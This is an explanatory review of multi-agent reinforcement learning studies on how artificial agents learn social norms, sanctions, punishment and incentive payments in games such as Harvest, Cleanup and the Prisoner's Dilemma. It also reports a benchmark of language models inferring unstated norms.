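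The mark removes most of the obstacles that selfish agents face in Harvest, because an offender's colour shows that it broke the rule and agents are rewarded immediately for hitting it.

Enforcers don't need to know the rule either. Hitting a marked agent is worth 15 points to an enforcer, whatever the mark is for, so an agent could be excellent at hunting offenders and still eat pink berries itself. The populations did learn to comply, but they learned it from being hit, since hitting others didn't teach them which berries to avoid.

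Köster and colleagues fixed the rules themselves so that they could add or remove a taboo and measure how this affected learning, which would be impossible if each population invented its own rules. They imposed a large penalty for misdirected hits so that agents wouldn't have too strong an incentive to punish, and they suggest that this penalty could represent a society's disapproval of those who punish the innocent.

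They also concede that they haven't shown that punishment will evolve, because they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for it. They leave open where such a reward might come from in human societies, but suggest, among other possibilities, that people might punish those who fail to punish. They conjecture that if the game also marked any agent that let an offender go, the others would learn to hit that agent too. This would give agents a reason to punish even without a reward for punishing the original offence, but the game would still be rewarding the second kind of hit, and the source of that reward would also need explaining.

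Köster and colleagues are similarly cautious about human history. Higher group returns in a simulation don't show that silly rules evolved because they help groups, since individuals who skip the effort of upholding them might do better than their neighbours. Silly rules may instead be easy signs of group membership, or people may pass them on along with useful customs because they can't tell the two apart. The researchers give the example of maize, which harms people who live on it unless they first soak it in an alkaline solution, a step many cultures follow without knowing why.

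Rewarding agents for punishing anyone who is marked would support a harmful rule just as well. If the game marked agents for eating any berry except the poisonous pink one, the same learning process would push them towards eating it. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) found a similar effect in people. In a variation on the public-goods game, punishment by peers could encourage people to take part in behaviour that harmed their group.

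People also differ from these agents in that many follow a rule when nobody can punish them. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found that 55 to 70 per cent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, even when anonymous and alone. Only the fines gave the berry agents a reason to avoid the harmless berry. If the fines stopped while training continued, the agents would presumably start eating it again.

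Newer tests keep the arbitrary rules but hide them from the agent. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn 48 invented norms from a community's reactions. *NormGym* (2026) contains 50 arbitrary norms that a newcomer must infer by watching how other agents behave and whom they sanction.

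## Learning from others' sanctions what the group disapproves of

In the berry game, the designers chose which colours to forbid and rewarded agents for zapping offenders. Vinitsky and colleagues did neither. Their agents watch whom the others zap, learn to predict those zaps, and receive an intrinsic reward for zapping the same kinds of target. The researchers call this design the Classifier Norm Model because it treats a norm as a classifier, a rule that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved.

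Every agent learns of every zap anywhere on the map but never sees another agent's rewards or policy. Inequity-averse agents need to know the others' rewards, and Vinitsky and colleagues argue that real systems often can't share this information. Self-driving cars and human drivers can both sanction others by honking, but a company may want to keep its cars' objective secret, and a human driver can't publish a reward signal.

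### Predicting the next zap

An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it is able to fire and another agent is in range. The model records firing as disapproval and not firing as approval, so agents mostly approve of one another by doing nothing. Every agent then receives a record of what the agent with the opportunity saw and whether it fired.

Each agent trains its own classifier on these records. The classifier is a neural network that takes an image $c$ and outputs a probability $\Psi(c)$ that a zap will follow. Training minimises the cross-entropy

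$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\big[z\log\Psi(c) + (1-z)\log(1-\Psi(c))\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of opportunities and $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if a zap follows and 2.3 if none does, so confident mistakes cost the most.

If zaps are rare, a classifier could score well by never predicting one. The researchers therefore sample 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch and average the loss over each group separately, which gives the two groups equal weight. As a result, a situation scores above 0.5 if it draws zaps at a higher rate than average. Suppose that agents zap on 6 per cent of their chances to hit a grey agent and 2 per cent of their chances to hit a red one, and that the two colours are equally common. The classifier should label grey as disapproved, even though the group lets grey agents pass 94 per cent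 of the time.

The intrinsic reward depends on this label:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) \geq 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, so an agent that ignored the label when firing would lose intrinsic reward unless the classifier disapproved of more than two thirds of its targets.

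Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm themselves. Their only reason to comply is that other agents zap them when they don't, and a second zap soon after the first takes away 10 points.

### One encounter in a berry field

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen agents and 384 squares where red, green or blue berries grow. Agents can replant a square in another colour. The chance that a square grows a berry is proportional to the number of squares of the same colour, so a field of one colour yields about 0.37 berries per step and an even mixture only 0.12. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green.

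The group therefore has to settle on a colour, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem, and overcome the free-rider problem, since every agent would rather eat than plant.

Suppose the field is mostly red and a grey agent, which has been eating without planting, comes within range of agent A. A's classifier takes the image from the previous step and labels the situation as disapproved. A's policy network receives that label and the current image and outputs the action to fire. In this game $\alpha$ is 0.2, so A's training reward goes up by 0.2. A loses no points by firing, but it can't move during that step. The grey agent freezes for 25 steps, and A may also get a berry that both were heading for.

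If the other agent had been red, A would have lost 0.4. That is less than the value of any berry, so a hungry agent may still gain by zapping a hard-working rival.

All sixteen agents now receive the image of the grey agent with the label "zap". Their classifiers become slightly more likely to classify grey agents as disapproved of, so each agent becomes more likely to earn a bonus by zapping them, which produces more such records. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Untrained agents zap free-riders and planters about equally often, so neither group has a reason to change, but the bandwagon effect widens any gap that arises by chance.

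In an early version of the game, agents also learned to look compliant by rapidly recolouring berries, so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers then changed the rules so that eating turns an agent grey with probability $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of the field in its most common colour. Agents in a nearly uniform field can therefore eat for a long time without losing their colour.

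### As many zaps, better aimed

The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one type outnumbers the other, and agents that clean both equally get no apples. The growth formula in the paper's appendix can't be right, because it gives almost the same growth rate for any mixture. An agent turns grey only when it eats its 21st apple in a row without cleaning.

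Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary actor-critic learners in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. The classifiers soon predicted zaps accurately. In the berry game, the most common colour grew to fill more than half of the field on average, and in the cleaning game the groups concentrated on one type of pollution. Collective return rose in both games, even after subtracting the points agents lost to zaps and without counting the bonuses.

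The new agents zapped about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so their gain must come from whom they zapped. Measurements in the berry game support this. The researchers compared an agent's chance of being zapped when it planted the dominant colour with its chance when it was grey, and with its chance when it planted the second most common colour. Both gaps were larger with the classifier. An agent could therefore learn from its own experience that planting the dominant colour was safest.

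Groups sometimes settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a group happens to plant blue early on and to zap free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group gets stuck on that colour. A rough calculation shows why such a group still does better than one with no norm. If the group eats every berry and berries go to agents at random, a blue field earns the group 0.37 points per step, a red or green field 0.55, and an even mixture only 0.16. Moving from an even mixture to blue therefore gains the group slightly more than moving from blue to red or green.

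Runs also varied widely around these averages. Some ended near a uniform red or green field, others near a uniform blue one, and one returned to complete free-riding late in training.

### Taking the model apart

The researchers freeze the classifiers after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game. The agents keep learning, but their classifiers of what the group disapproves of no longer update. The frozen classifiers stayed fairly accurate, so the pattern of zapping did not drift far from what the classifiers had learned.

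Vinitsky and colleagues tested three changes to the model, with ten runs for each, in the cleaning game, which has fewer agents and runs faster.

| Change | Effect on collective return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never freezes | Rises sharply early on, then quickly decays |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it observes itself | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with public sanctions |
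| Bonus and penalty both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still better than ordinary learners |

They are not certain why an unfrozen classifier fails, but they suggest two possible reasons. Agents may stop free-riding before the others stop zapping them, so the classifier learns to recommend zapping cooperators. Or, once nobody free-rides, the classifier may get no new examples of free-riders and lose the ability to recognise them, so free-riding returns.

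The way the researchers balance the training data could make the first problem worse. The classifier labels as disapproved whatever draws more zaps than average. When nearly everyone cooperates, that average comes mostly from cooperators, so some cooperators will be above it and be labeled as disapproved.

Freezing the classifiers weakens the claim that the norms emerge from the agents alone, because the researchers chose when to do it. They ran the agents without a freeze and noted when the classifier's accuracy, averaged over zaps and non-zaps, passed 90 per cent. For the cleaning game, they tried two freezing points and kept the earlier one. Without a freeze, the agents learned a good norm and then lost it. A group with frozen classifiers would also have trouble if the game changed and a different behaviour became the harmful one.

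Private sanctions probably work less well because each agent has much less to learn from. With sixteen agents and segments of 100 steps, public records can supply up to 1,600 events per segment, while an agent that learns only from its own opportunities gets at most 100.

In the last test, the penalty was smaller than the value of an apple, so an agent could profit from zapping a cooperator to get one more apple. Returns fell only slightly, so the model doesn't depend on misdirected punishment always being unprofitable.

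### Does a wish to conform explain punishment?

Vinitsky and colleagues reward agents for punishing in line with their group, so one might object that their work doesn't explain why agents punish free-riders.

They argue that people seem to have such a motive, and that the model takes it as given in order to explain how a group comes to agree on what to punish. The model does well on that question. Nobody told the agents to zap grey agents or to favour red berries, the outcome varied from run to run, and some groups enforced a norm that suited none of their members, as human groups sometimes do.

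The model explains less about why anyone would punish at a cost. A zap in these games costs no points, and the ordinary learners already fired about as often in the berry game, presumably to compete for food. Willingness to zap was never in short supply, and the bonus mostly redirected it. (Early on, the classifiers may even have been learning the rules of a brawl. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern to emerge was something as simple as zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry.)

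If zapping took 1 point from the zapper, as in the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, the berry game's bonus of 0.2 would not make up for the loss, and a bonus of 1 would only just do so. Whether the agents punished would then depend mainly on the size of the bonus the designer chose. The bonus also bypasses the second-order free-rider problem in the same way the bounty did.

The designers also made all agents know from the start that a zap means disapproval, and they added colours that show at a glance who has been working. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier, which takes a single image as input, can only learn norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace. They suggest training it on short video clips, which might let it recognise an agent that has just stripped a patch in Harvest.

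### Sanctions that pay for the dirty work

Punishment had little effect in Cleanup partly because a fine makes free-riding less rewarding without making cleaning more rewarding. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied sanctions that do both by transferring reward from one individual to another.

In the model, individuals sit on a grid, interact with their eight nearest neighbours, and learn by trial and error which role brings the highest reward. In one game they can hunt, forage, clean or be soldiers. Hunting is rewarded most but needs several hunters close together. Cleaners protect their neighbours from waste and soldiers protect them from raids, but neither role earns a reward.

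The group's norm is a table that gives, for every pair of roles, how much an individual in the first role gives to or takes from a neighbour in the second. The table starts with random numbers. A search procedure changes it a little at a time and keeps each change that raises a score, which is the group's average payoff minus a small amount for every rule in the table.

One resulting norm, for a settlement with a lot of waste, has only two rules. Each hunter takes up to 1.45 points from every neighbour that forages and gives 0.60 to every neighbour that cleans. Suppose one cleaner stands in the middle of eight hunters, and this pattern repeats across the grid. A hunt is worth 6 points, so each hunter keeps 5.4 after paying its cleaner, and the cleaner receives 4.8. If the cleaner went hunting, waste would build up around it until its hunting was worth nothing. The cleaner therefore does better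 to keep cleaning, even though it maximises only its own reward.

Groups with such norms did better than groups of selfish individuals, who all became foragers, and better than groups of altruists, and came closest to the best arrangement the researchers could find by assigning roles directly. The second game, about herders on a shared pasture, was harder. With the penalty for extra rules in place, the search found a norm that preserved the pasture in only 4 of 30 attempts in one environment and 7 of 30 in another. One successful arrangement included workers whose work had no effect but who helped by taking up space that another herder would have grazed.

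Yaman and colleagues assume more about punishment than Vinitsky and colleagues do. In Yaman's model, individuals don't choose whether to sanction, because the table determines when they must. The researchers justify this by assuming a metanorm, a further norm that makes everyone sanction as the group requires. They note that with compulsory sanctions, a suitable table could steer learners into any behaviour, useful or not. The search finds useful behaviours because it keeps only tables that raise the group's payoff. This selection stands in for competition between groups, though the simulation contains only one group.

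### Norms that need no punishment

The Classifier Norm Model achieves, among other things, agreement on a colour, and agreement doesn't always need enforcing. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) works through an example in the game of Chicken, building on a theory by the biologists Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay.

Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can stop or go. If both stop, each gets 3. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. Without a signal, each driver's best symmetric strategy is to stop at random two thirds of the time, which earns 2.33 on average.

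Now suppose a traffic light shows red to both drivers 40 per cent of the time and green to only one of them the rest of the time. When one driver sees red, the other also sees red with probability $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$. If the other driver obeys the light, stopping then has an expected payoff of about 2.14 and going about 2.0, so stopping is better. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going is better. Each driver earns 2.55 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players' actions depend on related signals and neither player gains by ignoring their own signal.

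Puelma Touzel defines a norm as a pair of beliefs, one about what to do on each signal and one about what the other player will do. Players in a population compare scores and copy whoever does better. Most starting mixtures of norms lead the population to obey the light. If the light shows red to both drivers less often, the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green also becomes stable and takes over from a sizeable share of starting mixtures. As with the groups that settled on blue berries, where a population ends up depends on where it begins.

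Drivers in this model don't punish each other, because running a red light already risks a crash. A signal alone works in Chicken, where the best action depends on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so no signal can make cooperation the better choice in a single round unless something, such as a fine, first changes the payoffs. The berry game contains both problems. Once most of a field is red, choosing red over green is mostly a coordination problem, but getting players to plant at all, when they could leave it to others, still requires enforcement.

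### Sanctions as news for onlookers

In the Classifier Norm Model, a zap punishes its target, and other agents learn from it what the group disapproves of. They use this to decide whom to zap, but an agent learns to avoid disapproved behavior mainly by being zapped itself.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, consider the information a sanction carries to be its more important part. Four of them had also worked on the Classifier Norm Model. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, as a language model does, rather than by maximising a reward. They ask, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this. A sanction is any information from other people that makes a likely action unlikely. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears it and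 so isn't punished, but you may change what your friend expects of the next one. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a forerunner of this theory, people can keep a norm in mind just by hearing about sanctions on others.

Leibo and colleagues argue that reward-based theories, in which they include the Classifier Norm Model, depend too heavily on numbers the modeller chooses. Small changes to those numbers can alter the results, and often little evidence favours one value over another. The bonus in the classifier model is a fair example, since its designers tried three sizes in the berry game and two in the cleaning game.

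Leibo and colleagues' own theory also starts with individuals who have already absorbed a culture, as a language model absorbs its training text, and they accept that it therefore explains less about where culture first came from. In the theory, people sanction because they have seen others sanction in similar situations. This explains how punishment persists in a group that already has it, even when it leaves the punisher worse off, but not how a group without it would begin to punish.

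The theory includes two conjectures but no experiments to test them. The first is that a population with established norms will tend to keep them. The second is that newcomers will adopt those norms, mainly by watching whom others sanction.

### Can newcomers pick up a norm by watching?

*NormGym* tests something close to the second conjecture, with language models as the newcomers. Each newcomer spends 200 steps among five to nine scripted agents in a setting such as a café or a clothing shop, where it can see every sanction. It isn't given the rule, which might be to use a particular door or to queue in a zigzag. It then attempts new tasks using whatever it has inferred, and succeeds only if it completes both goals without a violation.

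| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Deep Q-learning, separate network for each norm | 12.7% | 2.0% |

The figure for people overstates how well they typically do, because the researchers recruited 50 participants to attempt two norms each, from a set of 25, and counted only the best performance on each norm. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's performance when it is given the norm and when it isn't is better evidence. The model can follow these rules when it knows them, so most of its failures come from not working them out.

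The models could have worked out the norm from others' behaviour, but they made poor use of this. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after another agent was sanctioned, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that agents had to keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It then watched 173 moves break this supposed rule without a sanction, but gave up the belief only when one of its own moves was penalised. Many human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others.

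This is awkward for a theory that uses language models as stand-ins for people, although the conjecture is about people who have spent years in a culture, and the models had only 200 steps in a shop. The models' beliefs also improved mostly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the rules and being sanctioned for it. They seemed to stop learning about an unfamiliar rule once they had half understood it.

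A newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, so the benchmark measures whether it learns to comply but not whether it would sanction others. The researchers did train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm. This training alone left the model's success rate on unfamiliar norms at zero. Training it both to judge others' moves and to choose permissible moves itself raised that rate to 13.7 per cent, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching what others did.

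## Algorithms that learn whom to punish and how hard

In the Classifier Norm Model, a bonus gives agents a reason to punish, and they learn whom to punish from the group's zaps. Other researchers have changed the learner itself, either by adding penalties to its list of actions or by giving it a second network for choosing whom to fine. These designs differ in how much of the punishment decision the agent learns.

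### Penalties that go to the punisher

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each agent chooses at every step whether to cooperate or defect, and may also name in advance one of these moves to penalise. If its partner makes the named move, a penalty is taken from the partner's reward and added to the agent's. Otherwise, there is no penalty.

An agent loses nothing for a wrong guess and gains reward for a right one, so this isn't costly punishment. Schmid and colleagues chose this design to avoid the second-order free-rider problem, much as the bounty does in the berry game. But the bounty rewards only hits on marked offenders, whereas these agents gain reward by penalising any move they can predict.

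The agents were independent Q-learners, each with a small table of action values. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, some of the 100 runs without penalties ended in mutual defection. With a penalty of 2 points, the agents consistently cooperated after about 500 steps. Schmid and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a reward for the named move. Learning became less stable, and some reward sizes produced little or no cooperation.

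They then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public-goods version of the dilemma. Each agent could contribute 1 point to a pot, which the game doubled and split equally. The researchers paired agents at random at each step and let them penalise only their current partner, so each agent had six possible actions at any group size. More than 90 per cent of agents cooperated at every group size, while groups without penalties cooperated little and erratically. Larger penalties produced more cooperation, and the researchers tried penalties of up to 300 points to enforce a contribution of 1.

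Schmid and colleagues also counted which moves the agents penalised. In the groups of 64, with a penalty of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection. About ten cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation.

The last fourteen agents, which penalise cooperation, made the more profitable choice. Since about 60 of the 64 agents cooperate, naming cooperation as the action to penalise earns an agent roughly 150 points a step, while naming defection earns only 10. Cooperation survives because most agents make the less profitable choice. A defector's partner penalises defection about 50 times in 64, while a cooperator's partner penalises cooperation about 14 times in 64.

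An analysis of the two-player game likewise found no stable equilibrium, only cycles. Schmid and colleagues suggest that learning settled on cooperation anyway because the agents gradually reduced their exploration, to one random action in 10,000 by the end. If so, cooperation depends on the agents stopping exploration before most of them discover that they could profit by penalising cooperators.

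### A network that predicts harm

Punishers pay in Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), the method of Tang and colleagues. Each agent $i$ has a second neural network, the defection predictor, which takes in what $i$ sees and what the other agents are doing, and outputs a probability for each action that a target agent $j$ could take. Training adjusts these probabilities, written $\sigma$, to maximise

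$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[-r^i\right] + \beta H(\sigma).$$

The first term favours actions by $j$ that leave $i$ with little reward. The second, the entropy $H$, keeps the probabilities spread out, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. If training works perfectly and only the current step matters, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{-r^i/\beta}$, so the actions most harmful to $i$ get the highest probabilities.

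An action counts as defection if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions available. The severity of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any available action. Suppose $j$ has four actions, which would leave $i$ with 0, 0.5, 2 and 2 points, and $\beta = 1$. The probabilities are about 0.53, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.07, and the threshold is 0.25. The first action incurs the full fine, the second incurs 61 per cent of it, and the other two incur none. The punisher's fee shrinks in the same proportion.

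Tang and colleagues checked this scaling in two games with graded offences. In a public-goods game, the predictor set the full fine for contributing nothing, 79 per cent of the full fine for contributing 0.1, 70 per cent for contributing 0.2, and no fine for contributing the full point. In a hunting game, it set 36 per cent of the full fine for an ordinary selfish hunt, 54 per cent for one that also lowered payoffs by 0.2, and the full fine for one that lowered payoffs by 0.3.

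Severity is relative to the worst action available at the time, however mild that action is. If the four actions in the example left $i$ with 1.9, 2, 2 and 2 points, the first would have a probability of 0.27, just above the threshold, and would draw the full fine for 0.1 points of harm. The predictor also measures harm only to its own agent, so an APC agent would tend to overlook harm to others and might fine a rival for reaching an apple first.

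The printed formula counts only the reward in the same step, so it would miss damage that appears later, such as a stripped patch in Harvest. But APC dealt with delayed damage in one of the test games, so the actual training presumably counted later rewards too.

### Giving up on those who don't respond

Whether the agent punishes a detected defection also depends on a probability $p$, which falls when punishment hasn't been working. The agent divides time into windows and tracks how often each target defects in each one. A window counts as a failure if the target still defects more than a small tolerance allows, and its rate of defection either hasn't fallen since the previous window or is close to its earlier average. Then

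$$p = 1 - \text{the share of past windows that were failures}.$$

Windows 0 and 1 count as successes by default, and the share is taken from window 1 onwards. Against an agent that always defects, $p$ is therefore 1 up to window 2, then falls to one half, one third and so on, reaching one ninth at window 10. The punisher never stops altogether, but it spends less and less on a target that doesn't change.

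Tang and colleagues tested an APC agent against scripted opponents, and it behaved as intended. It fined constant defectors heavily at first and then less often, and it spared constant cooperators. When they fixed $p$ at 1, the agent kept fining a defector that could not learn. The rule's obvious weakness is that an opponent that could learn would escape most of its fines if it kept defecting for long enough.

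### Why the fine must exceed 0.1

Tang and colleagues prove that APC agents learn to contribute in a repeated version of their public-goods game. With $n$ players, a contribution of $e$ points and a pot that the game multiplies by $r$, a contributor pays $e$ and gets $er/n$ of it back. A player that keeps its points pays a fine $f$ to each of the other $n-1$ players' punishments. The player's share of the others' contributions and its own spending on punishment are the same whichever it chooses, so they cancel, and learning raises the probability of contributing when

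$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)f > 0.$$

With $n = 5$, $e = 1$ and $r = 3$, this condition becomes $0.6 - 1 + 4f > 0$, so the fine $f$ must exceed 0.1.

The proof assumes that all four other players impose the full fine for every failure to contribute, even if they contributed nothing themselves. If only $k$ of them punish, the fine must exceed $0.4/k$, so a single punisher would need a fine above 0.4. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7 in their experiments, so one reliable punisher would be enough, as would four that each punished slightly more than one offence in seven.

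The proof shows that if everyone punishes, everyone learns to contribute, but it also leaves open whether punishing is worth the cost to the punisher. That cost cancels only because an APC agent has to pay it. A player free to choose would save 0.7 by leaving the other three to punish an offender.

The group can lose many points getting there. If all five players defect and punish one another in full, each loses 2.8 points in fees and 2.8 in fines. The group therefore loses 28 points a round, whereas full cooperation would earn it 10.

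In simulations, Tang and colleagues varied the fine and the fee separately between 0 and 1.4. With a fine of 0.3 or more, the agents cooperated fully at every fee. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only if the fee was 0.4 or less, although according to the proof 0.2 is enough at any fee. Tang and colleagues think high fees make cooperation harder to learn. A fee that cancels out on average could still make learning harder by making rewards noisier, since an agent's spending varies with the number of others that defect.

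### Four games and seven rival methods

The main experiments used four video games in which every agent ran APC. The scores below show how well the agents ended up playing. They are the group's game rewards, averaged over five runs, without the fines and fees from punishment.

| Game | The dilemma | Fine and fee | APC | Untrained predictor | $p$ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Any coin gives 1 point, but taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
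| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Clearing a snow pile costs 4 points and gives everyone 6 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt, 4 agents | A hare gives 1 point. A stag gives 10, shared, but takes two hunters | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | Some agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently cut ordinary berries from 3 points to 1 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

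Groups that used an untrained predictor, which fines actions more or less arbitrarily, did very badly, so most of the benefit comes from fining the right actions. The adaptive probability made no difference here because agents that learn soon stop defecting, leaving little to punish. It saves money only against opponents that don't respond.

In the Coin Game, a thief gains 1 point and loses 1.1 if fined, so a partner must fine at least 91% of thefts to make stealing unprofitable.

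Tang and colleagues compared APC with seven other methods. Four of them got an extra action for punishing:

- independent actor-critic learners, which simply maximise their own reward;
- LOLA, whose agents take account of how their opponents will learn;
- social influence, which rewards agents for affecting what others do;
- D3C, whose agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others.

The independent learners failed in all four games. They kept taking each other's coins, left snow for others to clear, hunted hares and ate forbidden berries. Agents trained with LOLA or social influence cleared the snow, though more slowly than APC agents, and stole fewer coins but did not stop entirely. D3C did well in the Coin Game and Snowdrift, where it shares rewards and hardly needs punishment, but did worse than the independent learners in Foraging.

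This supports the earlier finding that a punishing action isn't enough for self-interested agents. A fifth method, which had a separate network for punishing and trained both networks on the whole group's reward, is harder to interpret. Its agents kept stealing coins even though each theft gains the group 1 point and loses it 2. Conflicting interests can't explain that, so the method may have needed more training or better tuning.

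The last two methods reward agents for punishing. One of them, Schmid and colleagues' betting scheme, did worse than the independent learners in every game except the Coin Game. Tang and colleagues say its agents neglected the game to collect penalties. This is unsurprising, since an agent can earn points from any predictable move its partner makes.

The other was the Classifier Norm Model. In the Coin Game, both of its agents ended up punishing everything the other did, collecting the bonus for punishing and never learning to collect coins. In a group of two, each agent learns what is normal from very few sources, so punishing everything can quickly come to seem normal to both. The comparison may not be fair, though. Tang and colleagues cite the division-of-labour study by Yaman and colleagues for this method, but individuals in that study don't choose whom to sanction, so it isn't clear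 how closely the version Tang and colleagues tested follows the original.

An APC agent learns which actions hurt it and how to avoid fines, but it doesn't learn to punish. The designers fixed the threshold for an offence, the formula for severity, the rule for giving up, and how much reward punishers and targets lose, and the agent's policy can't change any of them. The predictor also stops learning before the policy starts to train, so what the agent counts as an offence can't change as others find new ways to cheat. APC shows that well-aimed fines can bring self-interested learners to cooperate even when punishers lose as much reward as their targets, but it doesn't explain why such learners would start punishing.

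### When agents can decline to punish

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, the agents learn whom to punish. Each agent has one network for acting in the game and another that chooses whether to reward, fine or do nothing to each other agent. Rewarding or fining another agent by 1 point costs 0.1 points. The second network trains on the agent's own game reward minus these costs, so an agent should learn to punish only if punishing increases its own reward.

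A simplified one-step game shows why this breaks down. Each of ten agents chooses to contribute to a public good, defect, sit out for a fixed reward, or contribute and also pay $k = 0.35$ per defector to fine each one 2 points. An agent always earns more by contributing without punishing than by punishing, and the difference is $k$ times the expected number of defectors. From any starting mixture of strategies, the punishers die out and then cooperation collapses. If punishers also fine contributors that don't punish, those contributors lose their advantage, and some starting mixtures lead to lasting cooperation.

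The researchers based their own remedy on homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with one another. They added a training term that pushes agents that act alike in the game to reward and fine the same targets. For example, an agent that cleans the river moves towards the rewards and fines that other cleaners hand out. In the one-step game, they did the equivalent by switching contributors and punishers, with probability 0.2, to whichever of the two types was more common. This made stable cooperation possible again, from more starting mixtures than when punishers fined non-punishers.

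In Cleanup, some agents first learned to reward the cleaners while others ate apples without doing so, and the group's return fluctuated. As the homophily term took effect, the agents near the apples began to reward cleaners together and to fine agents that stood by the waste without cleaning. By the end, three agents ate apples and rewarded the two that cleaned. Without the term, the method did worse than every competing method in groups of five and ten.

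Homophily is also added by the designer, so punishment in this method doesn't arise from self-interest alone either. But the agents learn more for themselves than under APC, because they learn during play whom to fine or reward and whether to do so at all.

### Paying others to cooperate

The agents in Cleanup ended up relying on rewards, and some researchers have dropped fines altogether. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a network that can give rewards but not take them away. They argue that adding a "give reward" action isn't enough, because a reward, like a fine, mostly takes effect in later episodes, and the giver's algorithm doesn't credit it for those effects.

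Their method, LIO, works across episodes. The agents play one episode with the current payments, the recipients update their policies, and the agents play a second episode with the updated policies. Each payer $i$ then adjusts the weights $\eta^i$ of its payment network according to how its own game reward $J^i$ changed through the recipients' learning:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat{\theta}^j\right)^{T} \nabla_{\hat{\theta}^j} J^i.$$

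The first factor is the effect of the payment on what recipient $j$ learned, and the second is the effect of that learning on the payer. The equation isn't specific to payments, so in principle the same approach could train an agent to fine others. The punisher would then get the credit that it never gets within a single episode. However, the payer needs to know the recipients' policies or estimate them from the recipients' observations, actions and rewards.

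In a two-agent Cleanup with the zapping beam disabled, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. The pair collected far more than selfish or inequity-averse pairs, and nearly as much as a pair trained jointly on the total reward. LIO agents can also use payments to exploit a partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner paid its partner to cooperate and then defected.

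When Yang and colleagues trained the payment network in Cleanup, they set the cost of giving away a point at only 0.0001. They report that a much higher cost drives payments to zero before their benefits become measurable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents would learn to pay at a realistic cost, and an agent learning to fine others would face the same difficulty.

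Rewards can be better for the group than punishment. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), which presents an evolutionary model, points out that punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target, while a reward raises the group's total payoff whenever the recipient gains more than the giver gives up. However, punishment is no longer needed once everyone complies, whereas an agent rewarded for cleaning may stop if the rewards stop. When LIO was trained on a game where some agents must pull a lever so that another can leave, the lever-pullers were still receiving rewards at the end of training.

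Fixed payments and fixed fines work only at the scale of rewards for which the designer chose them. If the stakes in Tang and colleagues' public-goods game were ten times higher, the smallest fine that deters would rise from 0.1 to 1, and their fine of 0.7 would no longer deter anyone. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having agents exchange the difference between their rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. A neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust their training rewards.

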